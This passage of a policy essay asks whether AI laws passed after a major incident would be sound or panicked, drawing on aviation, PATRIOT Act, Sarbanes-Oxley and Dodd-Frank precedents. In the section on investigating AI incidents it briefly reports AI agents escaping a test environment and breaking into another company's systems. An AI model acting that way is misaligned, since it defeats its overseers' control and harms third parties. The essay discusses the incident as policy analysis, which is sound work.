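# Would AI regulation passed after a major incident be well designed or panicked?

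## How disasters lead to laws, and how to judge the laws

Governments have often passed safety laws soon after disasters. In 1937 Elixir Sulfanilamide, a liquid medicine sold without any safety testing, killed more than 100 people in the United States. The next year, as Gailmard, Spence and colleagues recount in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Congress required drug makers to show evidence of safety before selling a drug. Many people who work on AI policy expect a serious AI incident to lead to legislation in the same way. Some expect hasty and harmful law, others expect too little law, and others want legislatures to pass or draft something beforehand.

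A major incident is an event in which an AI system causes, or visibly comes close to causing, serious harm and draws wide public attention. A legislature might respond with a well designed law, which reduces the danger at a reasonable cost. It might instead pass a misdirected law that does not address what caused the incident, or an excessive one that burdens far more activity than the danger warrants. Or it might under-react, with a response too weak, too late or too short-lived to reduce the danger the incident revealed. Speed alone does not determine the outcome, since a law passed in a week can be good if somebody spent years working out its contents. A single act can also contain sound provisions, misdirected ones and gaps, because legislatures often bundle measures together.

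### Why existing proposals tend to win

The political scientist John Kingdon gave the best-known account of how a problem turns into a law in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) traces his account to the 1972 "garbage can" model, in which problems, solutions, participants and opportunities to make decisions exist independently and combine unpredictably.

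Kingdon described three streams. The problem stream consists of conditions that officials and the public have come to think need government action, whether after a dramatic event or complaints about an existing programme. In the policy stream, civil servants, academics, lobbyists and legislative staff write and revise proposals, often for years and often with nobody in power paying attention. The politics stream covers elections, public mood, organised pressure and officeholders' motives. A law becomes likely when the three meet, in what Kingdon called a policy window. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe the window as an often fleeting chance to join the streams.

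Existing proposals have an advantage because the window is short. A workable bill needs definitions, an agency to run it and the consent of several committees, and public attention rarely lasts long enough to start from nothing. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) conclude that advocates may need to prepare solutions before policymakers take an interest, because attention often shifts to another problem before anyone can consider the options from scratch. They add that most windows close without a major change.

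So the quality of a law passed after a disaster depends a good deal on which proposals already existed. That helps if specialists have spent the years before the disaster working on the right problem. But lawmakers can also adopt a proposal simply because it is ready, and its backers have every reason to present the latest disaster as the problem it solves.

### Disasters that change policy and disasters that do not

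In *After Disaster*, Thomas Birkland studied the events that open such windows. He used the term "focusing events" for sudden, visible and harmful events that put a problem on the political agenda. He compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that they led to different kinds of politics. The Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989 did highly visible damage and, by Birkland's account, ended a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress over oil-spill legislation. The 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island led to less concrete results. Its effects were invisible, and opinion on nuclear power had already polarised. Attention rose sharply after both events, but attention alone was not enough to bring lasting change.

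The contrast matters for AI because much of the debate concerns warning shots, which are incidents that reveal a larger danger but do limited damage themselves. Such an incident may resemble the Three Mile Island accident more than an oil spill that covers a coast.

A broader test gives even less support to the idea that disasters reliably produce reform. *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) compared 85 countries using each government's own scores, from 1 to 5, for its progress on 22 activities that reduce disaster risk. Countries with more frequent or more severe disasters in 2007–2011 did not improve their scores more by 2011–2015, and the weak relationship ran slightly the other way. The scores are self-reported and the disasters were floods, storms and the like, so the result may not apply to a single famous accident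 with a company to hold responsible. It is still evidence against assuming that enough damage will by itself produce better policy. *Under which conditions do extreme events support a paradigm shift*, a study of two centuries of Swiss flood management, notes that the same event, such as the Fukushima nuclear accident, has led to very different reactions in different places, so the event's own features cannot fully explain the response.

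### Four tests of design

Counting the laws that follow disasters does not show whether they were any good. Four tests help with that.

A law should address the cause of the incident, which has to be established first. It should cover the activities that create the risk and little else. Legislators should be able to correct it later, because they write such laws when they know least. They can do this, for example, through a compulsory review or a sunset clause, which ends a law or power on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Finally, an agency must be able to enforce the law, so it needs legal powers, staff and a requirement clear enough to check.

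The last two tests matter especially when a technology changes quickly. Gailmard and colleagues, who propose a reporting system for harmful AI events, recommend starting with narrow reporting criteria and keeping them current through sunset clauses, periodic reviews or rulemaking powers. They also warn that even a well-designed framework can fail if the agency in charge lacks staff and money.

The tests can conflict. A precise number in a statute is easy to enforce but hard to correct, while a broad duty that an agency fills in later is easy to correct but hard to enforce.

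### The crash of Colgan Air flight 3407

An air crash is a good first case because investigators published a detailed account of its cause, and Congress passed a law in response to the crash six months later.

On the night of 12 February 2009, a Colgan Air turboprop flying for Continental Airlines was approaching Buffalo, New York. It slowed until the stick shaker began vibrating the control column to warn of an approaching stall. In a stall, the wing meets the air at too steep an angle and loses lift, and the pilot has to lower the nose to recover. The captain instead pulled back on the column, and the wing stalled. He then pulled against the stick pusher, a second device that automatically forces the nose down. Less than half a minute after he first pulled back, the aircraft hit a house, killing all 49 people on board and one person on the ground.

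The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, published its report, *Loss of Control on Approach* (2010), a year later. The NTSB named the captain's response to the stick shaker as the probable cause. The contributing factors in its summary include the crew's failure to monitor airspeed and Colgan's poor procedures for choosing approach speeds in icing conditions.

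Congress passed the Airline Safety and Federal Aviation Administration Extension Act of 2010 on 29 and 30 July 2010. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates airlines. The table compares conclusions from the NTSB's *Colgan Findings* (2022) with the text of the act in the *Congressional Record* (2010).

| Subject | What the NTSB found | What Congress required |
|---|---|---|
| Stall recovery | Airline training did not fully prepare crews for an unexpected stall or cover recovery from a fully developed one | FAA rules obliging airlines to train pilots to recognise, avoid and recover from stalls |
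| Pilot records | Colgan did not use all available information about the crew, and its own training records lacked detail | An FAA database, including failed flight tests, for airlines to check before a pilot starts work |
| Fatigue | Fatigue likely impaired both pilots, to a degree the NTSB could not determine | New limits on flight and duty time, and a fatigue plan from each airline |
| Low-speed warnings | The airspeed display lacked an amber caution band, and an earlier audible warning might have prompted the crew to act | No provision |
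| Flight experience | No finding on minimum flight hours | An airline transport pilot certificate, with at least 1,500 flight hours, for every airline pilot |

The stall-training provision does best on the test of cause because it directly addresses the captain's error. The records database also addresses a real failure, since the captain had failed three flight tests for certificates or ratings before Colgan hired him and disclosed only one of them on his application. The fatigue rules also rest on a finding, but a weaker one. Colleagues saw the captain in the airline's crew room on the morning of the crash, and one saw him asleep there, but the NTSB did not list fatigue in its statement of probable cause.

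The 1,500-hour rule was a poor match for the crash. Before the act, only captains needed the airline transport pilot certificate, so the change affected first officers. But the first officer in the crash already had 2,244 hours. The captain, whose response caused the stall, had 3,379 hours and already held the certificate. None of the NTSB's 25 new recommendations concerned minimum hours. John Boccieri, a congressman and pilot who supported the bill, said in the House debate that even a crew with thousands of hours will not know how to recover if nobody has trained them on the aircraft's safety equipment.

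The 1,500-hour rule would still have stopped Colgan from hiring either pilot when it did, because the captain had only 618 hours and the first officer 1,470. But the first officer was 30 hours short and would have made that up within weeks. The NTSB found that the captain had never built a good foundation in instrument flying early in his career, and more hours might have helped with that. He might equally have flown them in clear weather in a small aircraft, though, which is presumably why Congress also told the FAA to require some experience of difficult conditions.

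The act required stall training for every airline pilot, which makes sense because any of them could encounter a stall. Its universal minimum of flight hours is harder to justify, because it keeps out capable newcomers along with weak ones. Congress also ordered a narrower measure, yearly unannounced inspections of the regional airlines that fly under contract to larger carriers. The bill's sponsor, Jerry Costello, said regional airlines had been involved in the last seven fatal US airline accidents.

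As for correction, Congress ordered a review of the records database every three years and an update of each airline's fatigue plan every two, but it attached no expiry date or review to the 1,500-hour minimum. It let the FAA count academic courses towards the total if the agency judged that they would improve safety more than the full hours would, but only Congress can change the minimum itself.

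The hours rule does best on enforcement. An inspector can check a logbook, and Congress made the certificate requirement take effect after three years even if the FAA missed its deadline for writing the rules. The hours rule had the weakest link to the cause of the disaster of any provision, but it was among the easiest to enforce, which is probably part of why it appealed to legislators.

Kingdon's streams explain much of the rest. The crash supplied the problem. The politics came largely from the victims' families, who travelled to Washington more than 30 times in 17 months at their own expense. The rules already required 1,500 hours for captains, so Congress had only to extend the requirement to first officers. The window had a deadline because the FAA's authority to operate was about to expire, and the House attached the safety measures to a two-month extension. The House had passed an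 earlier version of the safety bill in October 2009, before the NTSB finished its report. Some of the debate after the report still contradicted its findings. Louise Slaughter, a New York congresswoman, told the House that the pilots had no idea how to fly through ice, although the NTSB had concluded that ice did not affect their ability to control the aircraft.

Defenders of the hours rule point to the safety record since. After the Colgan crash, no US passenger airline had an accident on that scale for almost sixteen years, until a regional jet and an Army helicopter collided near Washington in January 2025. That is a striking change from the years before 2009, and critics who call the whole act a panicked mistake have to explain it. It is weaker evidence for the hours rule in particular, because Congress changed training, rest, records and hours together, and the accident record doesn't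 show how much each change contributed. Comparing pilots hired above and below the threshold, at the same airline and with the same training, would be a better test.

### How aviation investigators establish a cause

This comparison requires an account of the crash that neither the airline nor its regulator wrote. The NTSB is independent of the FAA, and Congress has charged it with evaluating how well other government agencies protect safety. In the Colgan case, it criticised the FAA's oversight of fast-growing airlines, which the FAA might have been slow to do if it had investigated itself.

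The NTSB also does not assign blame or legal liability. Its report describes the captain's response as inappropriate, but only to explain the crash. Federal law bars NTSB reports from evidence in civil suits for damages, so investigators can write candidly without deciding who pays. Victims can still sue, but their lawyers have to prove the case with other evidence.

The NTSB has this independence, but its recommendations are not binding. The Board had asked for low-airspeed alerts in 2003 and stick-pusher training in 2007, and in its Colgan report it rated the FAA's response to both as unacceptable. Congress left the FAA free to refuse recommendations, but the 2010 act required the Secretary of Transportation to report every year on outstanding airline-safety recommendations and explain each refusal.

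Investigators would learn slowly if they had to wait for crashes, so the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs with the FAA, collects voluntary reports of near misses and other safety incidents. Gailmard and colleagues note that it protects people who report from civil liability and from FAA penalties such as the suspension of a pilot's certificate, and that the public sees only anonymised reports. The NTSB similarly said that airlines' programmes for collecting flight data to spot risky flying depend on confidentiality, which the law at the time did not guarantee if airlines had to share the data with the FAA. But confidentiality makes it harder for outsiders to check what the reports contain, and voluntary systems miss events that nobody chooses to report. Proposals for an AI investigation body face the same trade-off, with the added difficulty that AI developers know far more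 about their systems than any regulator does.

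## Four views of what an AI disaster would produce

People who expect a major AI incident to change the law disagree about what legislators would do under pressure, and so about when to draft laws and vote on them. Their views do not match the usual division between supporters and opponents of regulation. Some prominent critics of AI regulation have asked Congress for a statute, and some supporters think detailed laws written a few years ago would have failed.

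### Hasty laws that last

Libertarians and accelerationists, who want AI to develop as fast as possible, expect fear to produce harmful laws that nobody repeals. In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economic historian Robert Higgs gave the best-known account of why such laws last. He argued that the US government grew during wars and depressions and then shrank only part of the way back, because agencies, precedents and public expectations outlived the emergency. Higgs also coined the term "regime uncertainty". *The Nationalization of AI Threatens Innovation and the American Mind*, in The Daily Economy, explains that he applied it to the late 1930s, when business owners stopped investing because they no longer trusted the rules to stay the same.

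In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), the economist Timur Kuran and the law professor Cass Sunstein explained how fear can grow after an accident. People judge a danger partly by how easily they can recall an example. They talk about a vivid accident, which makes it even easier to recall, and doubters keep quiet to avoid looking callous. Activists can deliberately feed this process with campaigns. The theory suggests that the level of alarm is a poor measure of the risk, but it doesn't show that every alarm is false, and Kuran and Sunstein accepted that some of these campaigns do good.

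Adam Thierer, a policy analyst at the R Street Institute, has long made a similar case about technology. In *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024) said that panics about AI were especially common in 2023 and early 2024. Thierer instead favours "permissionless innovation". R Street Institute's *The high price of regulating AI* summarises this as allowing experiments unless a technology poses a concrete, near-term threat, and passing targeted laws against specific abuses.

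The law scholar Kevin Frazier calls the laws he fears "panic policies". His main example, in *Beware of panic policies* (2026), is a proposal by the American Academy of Pediatrics in November 2001 to require a separate aircraft seat for every infant. Parents would have had to buy another ticket, and some would have driven instead, which is much more dangerous. A group of paediatricians calculated that even if nobody switched to driving and the seat cost only $20 per round trip, the rule would cost about $4.3 million per discounted life-year. The example shows how a safety rule can push people towards something riskier, but it is weaker evidence that panic becomes law, because the FAA rejected the proposal.

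Dickinson and Frazier (2025), in *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, put more weight on how long statutes last. Companies reorganise around a new law, and the people who earn a living from compliance then defend it. A large state's mistake can also spread, as when California's flammability rule for furniture effectively became a national standard and brought potentially toxic flame retardants with it. Dickinson and Frazier would leave most AI harms to the courts, but they want any statute that legislators insist on passing to include sunset clauses, compulsory reviews and "sunrise clauses", which delay a law until an agency can enforce it. They doubt that legislators will accept these, since voters reward visible action.

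Dean Ball, the main staff writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, has a further reason for waiting. He told the 80,000 Hours podcast in December 2025 that nobody yet knew enough about the technology to take big steps, and that early rules could lock in a bad outcome. For example, a future model might learn new skills on the job either because developers gave it a huge working memory, which would change little for regulators, or because it kept updating itself as it worked, which would create quite different risks. A law that assumed the first would suit the second badly. Ball also expected interest groups to turn a regulator meant for catastrophic risks into a tool for protecting jobs.

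Waiting has risks too. Courts mostly act after the harm, and Ball himself joked on 80,000 Hours about suing al-Qaeda for a pandemic. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, argued that legislators who wait until a danger is plain may have no time left to build an agency, while those who start early can learn from running one. Ball replied that being 60 or 70 per cent sure of a forecast is not enough to impose policy on everyone else. That standard is reasonable for a sweeping law but harder to defend for a modest reporting duty. Ball makes the same distinction in practice. He opposed SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on catastrophic AI risks, but supported its narrower successor, SB 53, in 2025, partly because newer models had convinced him that the risks were closer.

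In June 2026, the US government used its export-control powers to make Anthropic, the developer of Claude, withdraw its two most advanced models. In *What’s Worse Than an “FDA for AI”?*, Thierer and the policy analyst Neil Chilson responded by asking Congress for a statutory framework with clear standards and transparent procedures. In *Leviathan Waking*, Ball described a swing from implausibly permissive to incomprehensibly strict within weeks, and also asked Congress for a law. Asking for a statute is consistent with their earlier views, because a statute can restrain officials as well as companies. But the episode weakens the case for having no law, since frightened officials can use powers they already hold.

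### Legislating before the disaster

In October 2024, Anthropic's *The case for targeted regulation* urged governments to act within eighteen months, warning that delay could lead to "poorly-designed, knee-jerk regulation" that held back progress without preventing disasters. Anthropic based the deadline on how fast models were improving. On one test of real-world coding problems, the best score had risen from 1.96 per cent to 49 per cent in a year.

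The essay set out three principles. The first, transparency, would require companies to publish their safety policies and risk evaluations, and somebody would check that the statements were true. A company could comply by publishing a very weak policy, so the second principle was that the law should also give companies an incentive to adopt effective ones. For example, a regulator might list the dangers a policy must address and leave the methods to the company. The third was simplicity and focus, meaning the rules should impose no burden unrelated to the danger.

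Anthropic based its proposal on its own Responsible Scaling Policy, which requires stricter safeguards only once a model reaches a defined level of capability. Such a law would focus on the riskiest models and be fairly easy to revise. Anthropic left enforcement vague, saying it was uncertain which mechanism would work best.

The eighteen months ended in April 2026. That June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which listed the transparency laws the company had supported: SB 53 in California, the RAISE Act in New York and, in early 2026, SB 315 in Illinois. Congress had passed no equivalent. So a few states had acted on Anthropic's first principle, but governments had done much less about the second.

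David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, condemned Anthropic's campaign as "regulatory capture", which means bending regulation to serve the regulated firm. In remarks quoted in *What’s Worse Than an “FDA for AI”?*, he also blamed the company for state laws that he said were hurting start-ups. Anthropic does have an interest here, as a large developer can afford lawyers that a small one cannot. In answer to this concern, the 2024 essay said that quick tests would clear any model incapable of catastrophic harm and spare it further delay. How well that protects small firms depends on where the law sets its thresholds. Dickinson and Frazier point out that a threshold based on computing power will cover more and more ordinary models as computing grows.

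Amodei's account of 2023 and 2024 raises a bigger difficulty for anyone who wants to legislate before a disaster. He writes that nobody knew then what form the risks would take, so a detailed law would probably have imposed pointless duties and missed the main dangers. He says Anthropic had this problem several times with its voluntary policies, and that requirements of little importance could end up taking 95 per cent of the compliance effort. Ball makes a similar argument. Anthropic concluded that early laws should gather information, which legislators could use to write stricter ones later.

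By June 2026 Amodei thought it was time for stricter laws, mainly because Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model had shown that AI posed real risks to cybersecurity. He proposed that qualified outsiders test every model above a computing threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. Under his plan, the government could then block a release that posed an unacceptable risk, subject to protections against political favouritism. The export-control order came days later. *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?* suggests the order may even have helped Anthropic by setting a precedent for licences, although Anthropic lost its products.

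### Drafting now and passing later

A legislature that won't act before a disaster may still take up a finished draft afterwards, as Kingdon's account of policy windows would predict. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) applies the idea to international agreements. The British think tank says rapid progress may become politically feasible only in a crisis, though it does not call a crisis desirable. One of its precedents is an American-led plan to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of greenhouse gases. The plan had been fully drafted for years before governments agreed the Kigali Amendment in 2016.

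Chatham House compares three crises. It attributes the strong response to the 2008 financial crisis to four conditions:

- The harm fell on all the major economies.
- Institutions such as central banks and the G20 already existed.
- Experts understood how the crisis was spreading.
- A few officials had the authority to act quickly.

The WannaCry ransomware attack of 2017 infected more than 200,000 computers in a day and disrupted British hospitals. Britain reorganised its response to cyberattacks, but little changed internationally because no institution had jurisdiction. COVID-19 killed more than 7 million people by official counts but led to few lasting international arrangements. Chatham House blames disputes over the virus's origin, politicised expertise, a weak World Health Organization and governments that put their own countries first.

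Three cases chosen for their variety cannot show that the four conditions cause reform. Chatham House also measures how much governance a crisis produced, and concedes that whether the 2008 response succeeded is still disputed. The comparison is still a useful warning about AI. The United States and China could easily argue over who caused an AI disaster, and private companies would hold most of the evidence. That situation seems closer to COVID-19 than to 2008.

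American advocates have made the same case for domestic law. An opinion column in The Progressive calls for prepared legislation "on the shelf" and a legal power to shut down a dangerous system as soon as a crisis begins. In *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, the blogger gabsherm cites a precedent from cybersecurity. A government commission published more than 80 recommendations in 2020, nine months before the SolarWinds hack became public. Congress drew heavily on them for its 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents.

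However, advance preparation helps any group that does it. gabsherm also lists the PATRIOT Act, which was built mainly on surveillance proposals that had been waiting for political support, and counts more than 3,500 registered federal lobbyists on AI. Drafts can also go out of date before a crisis comes. Chatham House therefore suggests writing them in separate modules, so that governments can choose the parts that fit the crisis. It also wants emergency powers that start automatically under conditions set in advance, with courts able to review their use.

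Legislators could also pass a law now and delay its effect. The Institute for Law & AI, a research group, has published one such proposal by two writers who usually disagree about how much to regulate (LawAI 2026). Their law would take effect only once AI could do the compliance work cheaply. In their example, the trigger is a tool that identifies the models covered by the law with error rates of no more than 1 per cent, at a cost of no more than $10,000 per model. This would give supporters of regulation a commitment and opponents a delay. The two writers acknowledge that an unwilling administration could keep the law from taking effect by never declaring that the tool exists.

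### Investigating an AI incident

Many of the same people want the means to investigate a disaster in place before it happens. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. At an event the next month, LawAI's Mackenzie Arnold called for mandatory incident reporting and powers of investigation before the next major incident. Arnold and a co-author also proposed a federal investigator modelled on the NTSB. They complained, Common Dreams reported, that as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the breach had done so with OpenAI's consent. In November, members of both parties proposed a review board that would cover both cybersecurity and AI (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*).

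Congress could copy the NTSB's legal position fairly closely by giving an AI board the power to demand documents and testimony and keeping it separate from the regulator. *Beyond Training* (2026) says that without this separation, companies tend to suppress incident reports and regulators tend to politicise them. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) departs from the aviation model by proposing that the investigating agency be able to order companies to make changes. That would fix the NTSB's main weakness, but the agency might later have to investigate a failure of its own orders.

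After a plane crash, investigators can usually recover wreckage and flight recorders. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) explains that much of the most relevant evidence about an AI system exists only briefly. This includes the model's internal activity and the full text it was working from, which companies rarely save. A regulator starts with the reported outputs and whatever else the company provides. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) therefore recommends that incident reports identify the exact version of the model and its settings, and that investigators in serious cases get secure access to that version. A board created after an incident could not recover logs that nobody kept, so the case for setting rules in advance is especially strong for record-keeping.

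A crash is also hard to hide, whereas an AI developer may be the only one who knows that something went wrong. The EU's AI Act makes providers investigate their own incidents, but *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) finds no specific requirement for providers of AI systems to report the results. Even with a duty to report, some incidents may go unreported. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, possibly because the scope of the duty was unclear. *The Law of Stop* (2026) describes one possible remedy, a proposal by Amodei to place independent evaluators inside the leading laboratories, with the same access as employees and a right to publish.

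Thierer objects that reporting would expose companies to lawsuits. In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*, a representative of the Future Society, a non-profit, replies that a company with a record of reporting incidents and learning from them can more easily show a court that it acted reasonably. That may not reassure a company whose report describes its own negligence. Congress could protect companies more by keeping investigators' reports out of civil trials, as it does in aviation.

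### Why an incident might change little

All these plans assume a disaster would move governments to act. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, gave a reason to doubt this in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). He drew on a 1968 experiment in which smoke seeped into a room where people were filling in forms. Three-quarters of those who were alone reported it, but only a tenth did when two actors beside them ignored it. Yudkowsky argued that a fire alarm works by making it socially safe to leave, that nothing would do the same for advanced AI, and that respectable people would keep saying it was too early to worry.

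Yudkowsky was writing about signs that powerful AI was near, not accidents, but his argument also applies to warning shots. An incident that does limited damage lets people conclude that the system failed safely, or that one company was careless. Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, replied in *Beyond Fire Alarms* (2021) that groups often act on a danger without any single alarm, as evidence builds and concern becomes more respectable. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, argues against waiting for warning shots. Her position is compatible with both essays, because people who have never heard of a danger are less likely to recognise a small example of it.

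Recent aviation politics suggests that even a fatal accident with an official investigator may not be enough to get safety legislation passed. Eighteen months after the January 2025 collision near Washington, the head of the NTSB was still urging Congress to end a standoff over competing safety measures (Shepardson, 2026, *NTSB chair urges Congress to pass aviation safety legislation*). Talks were continuing in October (Roll Call, 2026, *Army findings inject urgency into air safety bill talks*). AI bills have also stalled. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor.

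Governments may not need a disaster to act. Amodei thought in June 2026 that policymakers were unusually open to action because they could see what the new models could do and because the public had turned against leaving AI unregulated. No catastrophe had happened, so if he is right, waiting for one would waste an existing chance to regulate. But openness does not guarantee legislation, and the House's record that summer gives some reason for caution.

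### The facts in dispute

Much of this disagreement depends on two factual questions. The first is whether laws passed after disasters usually turn out badly. Frazier's caution and Anthropic's urgency both depend on this being true, while Chatham House's advice makes most sense if the quality of these laws varies and preparation improves it. The second is whether AI incidents provoke too much action or too little. The answer could differ between branches of government, since an administration can use its existing powers to overreact within days while the legislature that could correct it passes nothing.

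## What was passed after 9/11, Enron, the 2008 crisis and Three Mile Island

Four American cases help test the claim that laws passed after disasters usually turn out badly. All four are famous because a large response followed, so they cannot show how often disasters produce bad law. But researchers have studied each response for more than a decade, and the responses differ a good deal in how quickly they came and who wrote them.

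| Event | Main response | Time taken | Where the contents came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks of 11 September 2001 | PATRIOT Act | 45 days | Largely earlier requests from the Justice Department |
| Enron's bankruptcy, December 2001 | Sarbanes-Oxley Act | 8 months | Long-standing proposals on company boards and auditors, plus a new audit regulator |
| Lehman Brothers' bankruptcy, September 2008 | Dodd-Frank Act | 22 months | A Treasury plan of 2009, older academic proposals and some unrelated bills |
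| Three Mile Island accident, March 1979 | Action plan of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission | 14 months | Investigations of the accident |

### The PATRIOT Act

The PATRIOT Act gave federal investigators wider powers to search, wiretap and collect records. Congress could pass it quickly because most of its surveillance proposals already existed. In 2000, for instance, the Clinton administration had proposed extending the law on devices that log telephone numbers to cover internet traffic. After the attacks, the Senate passed the act by 98 votes to 1.

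This case weakens the argument that drafting laws in advance prevents bad ones. Critics object mainly to the powers themselves, and officials had asked for many of those powers when there was no emergency.

The law professor Orin Kerr defended the act in *Internet Surveillance Law After the USA PATRIOT Act* (2003), arguing that its internet provisions made modest changes and that some protected privacy. Before 2001, it was unclear whether any statute stopped the police from collecting the addressing information on emails without a court order. The act made clear that they needed one, although the standard for getting it was low. Kerr makes a good case for the provisions he examined, but the act's most criticised use was under its section on business records.

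After a 2006 amendment, Section 215 of the Patriot Act let the FBI ask a secret court for "any tangible things" relevant to a terrorism investigation. The court accepted the government's argument that the records of nearly every telephone call in the United States were relevant, because investigators could not know beforehand which ones would matter. The National Security Agency stored the numbers, times and durations of the calls, but not the conversations. The public learned of the programme in June 2013, when the contractor Edward Snowden leaked documents about it.

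The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, reported on the programme in January 2014. It concluded, by three votes to two, that Section 215 did not authorise the programme and that the government should end it. The board found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the phone records had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation.

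Congress had set sixteen surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005. In 2006 it made fourteen of them permanent and gave Section 215 a new expiry date, which it extended several times while the phone programme was still secret. The sunset clause made a difference only after the leak. Section 215 was due to expire on 1 June 2015, so its supporters could not wait for the controversy to pass. The section lapsed for a day before Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which ended bulk collection and made investigators ask phone companies for records matching a specific search term. In March 2020 Congress failed to renew the wider version of Section 215, and it expired.

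So the sunset clause did eventually lead to the law being corrected, but only after more than thirteen years and a leak. Legislators cannot review a power properly if they don't know, or can't discuss, how officials are using it. An AI law that let security agencies examine models in secret would have the same problem.

Some powers had no expiry date, including one that let investigators search a home and tell the occupant later. In the 2013 fiscal year, the federal courts counted more than 11,000 requests for such warrants or for extensions. Most involved drugs, and only 51 involved terrorism. The provision therefore does badly on the test of whether a law covers the risk and little else.

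The PATRIOT Act is a weaker comparison for AI regulation in terms of who bears the burden. It mainly expanded the government's power over individuals, who had no lobby like the one AI developers can afford. Sarbanes-Oxley and Dodd-Frank are closer in this respect because both imposed costs on large companies.

### Sarbanes-Oxley

Enron, an energy company, collapsed after revelations that its accounts had hidden large debts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had also earned large consulting fees from the company. The House passed a bill in April 2002, but the Senate did not act until a second accounting scandal broke that summer, at the telecoms company WorldCom.

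*The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance* (Romano, 2005) is the best-known case against the law Congress passed after Enron. Romano, a law professor at Yale, argued that Congress had adopted remedies that campaigners were already promoting, some with little or no relation to Enron's failure. For example, the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of financial markets, had tried to stop auditors from selling consulting to the companies they audited. He had to settle for a partial ban in 2000, and Enron's failure gave supporters of a wider ban another chance.

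Romano compared four parts of the act with the research available on each:

- **Audit committees.** The act required every member of the board committee that oversees a company's accounts to be independent of the company. Ten of sixteen studies found that full independence brought no improvement.
- **Consulting.** The act banned auditors from selling many other services to their audit clients. Of 25 studies, 19 gave no support for a ban. Fifteen of these found no link between such services and the quality of audits, and three found that audits got better.
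- **Loans to executives.** Senators replaced a duty to disclose these loans with an outright ban, without debate on the Senate floor. The one relevant study suggested that many loans helped executives buy shares in the company, which was their purpose.
- **Certification.** The act made chief executives and finance chiefs vouch for their company's accounts. Romano found only two studies, both of an earlier SEC rule, and concluded that some investors might have benefited.

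The audit-committee rule may even have targeted the wrong quality. A few studies found that having a financial expert on the committee mattered more than full independence, but Congress only required companies to disclose whether they had one. Romano acknowledged that these studies could not prove causation, because well-run companies may choose different boards. Her stronger complaint is that much of the research already existed in 2002 and Congress ignored it.

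However, she did not assess the whole act. *SOX after Ten Years* (Coates and Srinivasan, 2014) reviewed more than 120 studies and treated two other parts as the act's core. One created a new regulator for auditors, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. The other, in Section 404, required auditors to report on companies' internal controls, meaning their procedures for preventing fraud and theft. This requirement caused most of the complaints about cost.

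The best evidence on Section 404 comes from an exemption for companies worth less than $75 million. Companies just above the line resembled those just below it, so a difference between them probably reflected the law. One study that Coates and Srinivasan reviewed found that complying raised audit fees by 86 per cent, or about $528,000 for the average company near the line. It also found that companies above the line reported their earnings more cautiously. The study is weak evidence about large companies, for which the extra cost was smaller relative to their size.

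Other evidence suggests that auditing improved. After the act, about half of 1,233 small audit firms stopped auditing public companies, and their clients moved to firms that did better work. The share of detected corporate frauds that auditors uncovered rose from 6 to 24 per cent. But the scandals had also frightened companies and investors, and stock exchanges changed their rules at about the same time. Coates and Srinivasan concluded that financial reporting had probably improved, but that research had not shown how much of the improvement was due to the act, and that nobody could yet say whether the act's benefits exceeded its costs.

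They agreed with Romano that there was scant evidence for the consulting ban but disagreed about audit committees. Most of the studies they reviewed linked committee independence with better reporting, although these too were mainly correlational. Brown (2006) had taken a similar middle position in *Criticizing the Critics*, accepting that the drafting was uneven but arguing that the act seemed to have improved how companies were run. The "quack" label therefore fits some provisions much better than the act as a whole.

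Romano also expected mistakes made in a crisis to last. Congress had taken more than sixty years to repeal the Glass-Steagall Act, a Depression-era law that separated commercial from investment banking. She proposed that emergency laws include sunset clauses, with outside experts reviewing the evidence before any renewal. Section 404 changed much sooner. The new audit regulator relaxed its requirements in 2007, after which most companies in an SEC survey reported meaningful savings. In 2010 Congress made the exemption for small companies permanent. Coates and Srinivasan see these changes as part of the original design, since Congress had given the regulator power to adjust the rules.

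Sarbanes-Oxley applied to nearly all large public companies at once, so researchers had almost nothing to compare them with. Legislators can make a law easier to evaluate by phasing it in or exempting some companies at first, and this lesson carries over to AI fairly well. But legislators responding to a new kind of AI failure may find no studies of the proposed remedies, whereas in 2002 Congress could have consulted years of research on auditors.

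### Dodd-Frank and the case for acting in a crisis

Congress took nearly two years to pass the Dodd-Frank Act, so haste cannot explain its faults. The Act covered banks, derivatives, mortgages and much else. Romano still criticized it in *Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law*, arguing that Congress responds to financial crises reflexively, with huge increases in regulation and little regard for the consequences.

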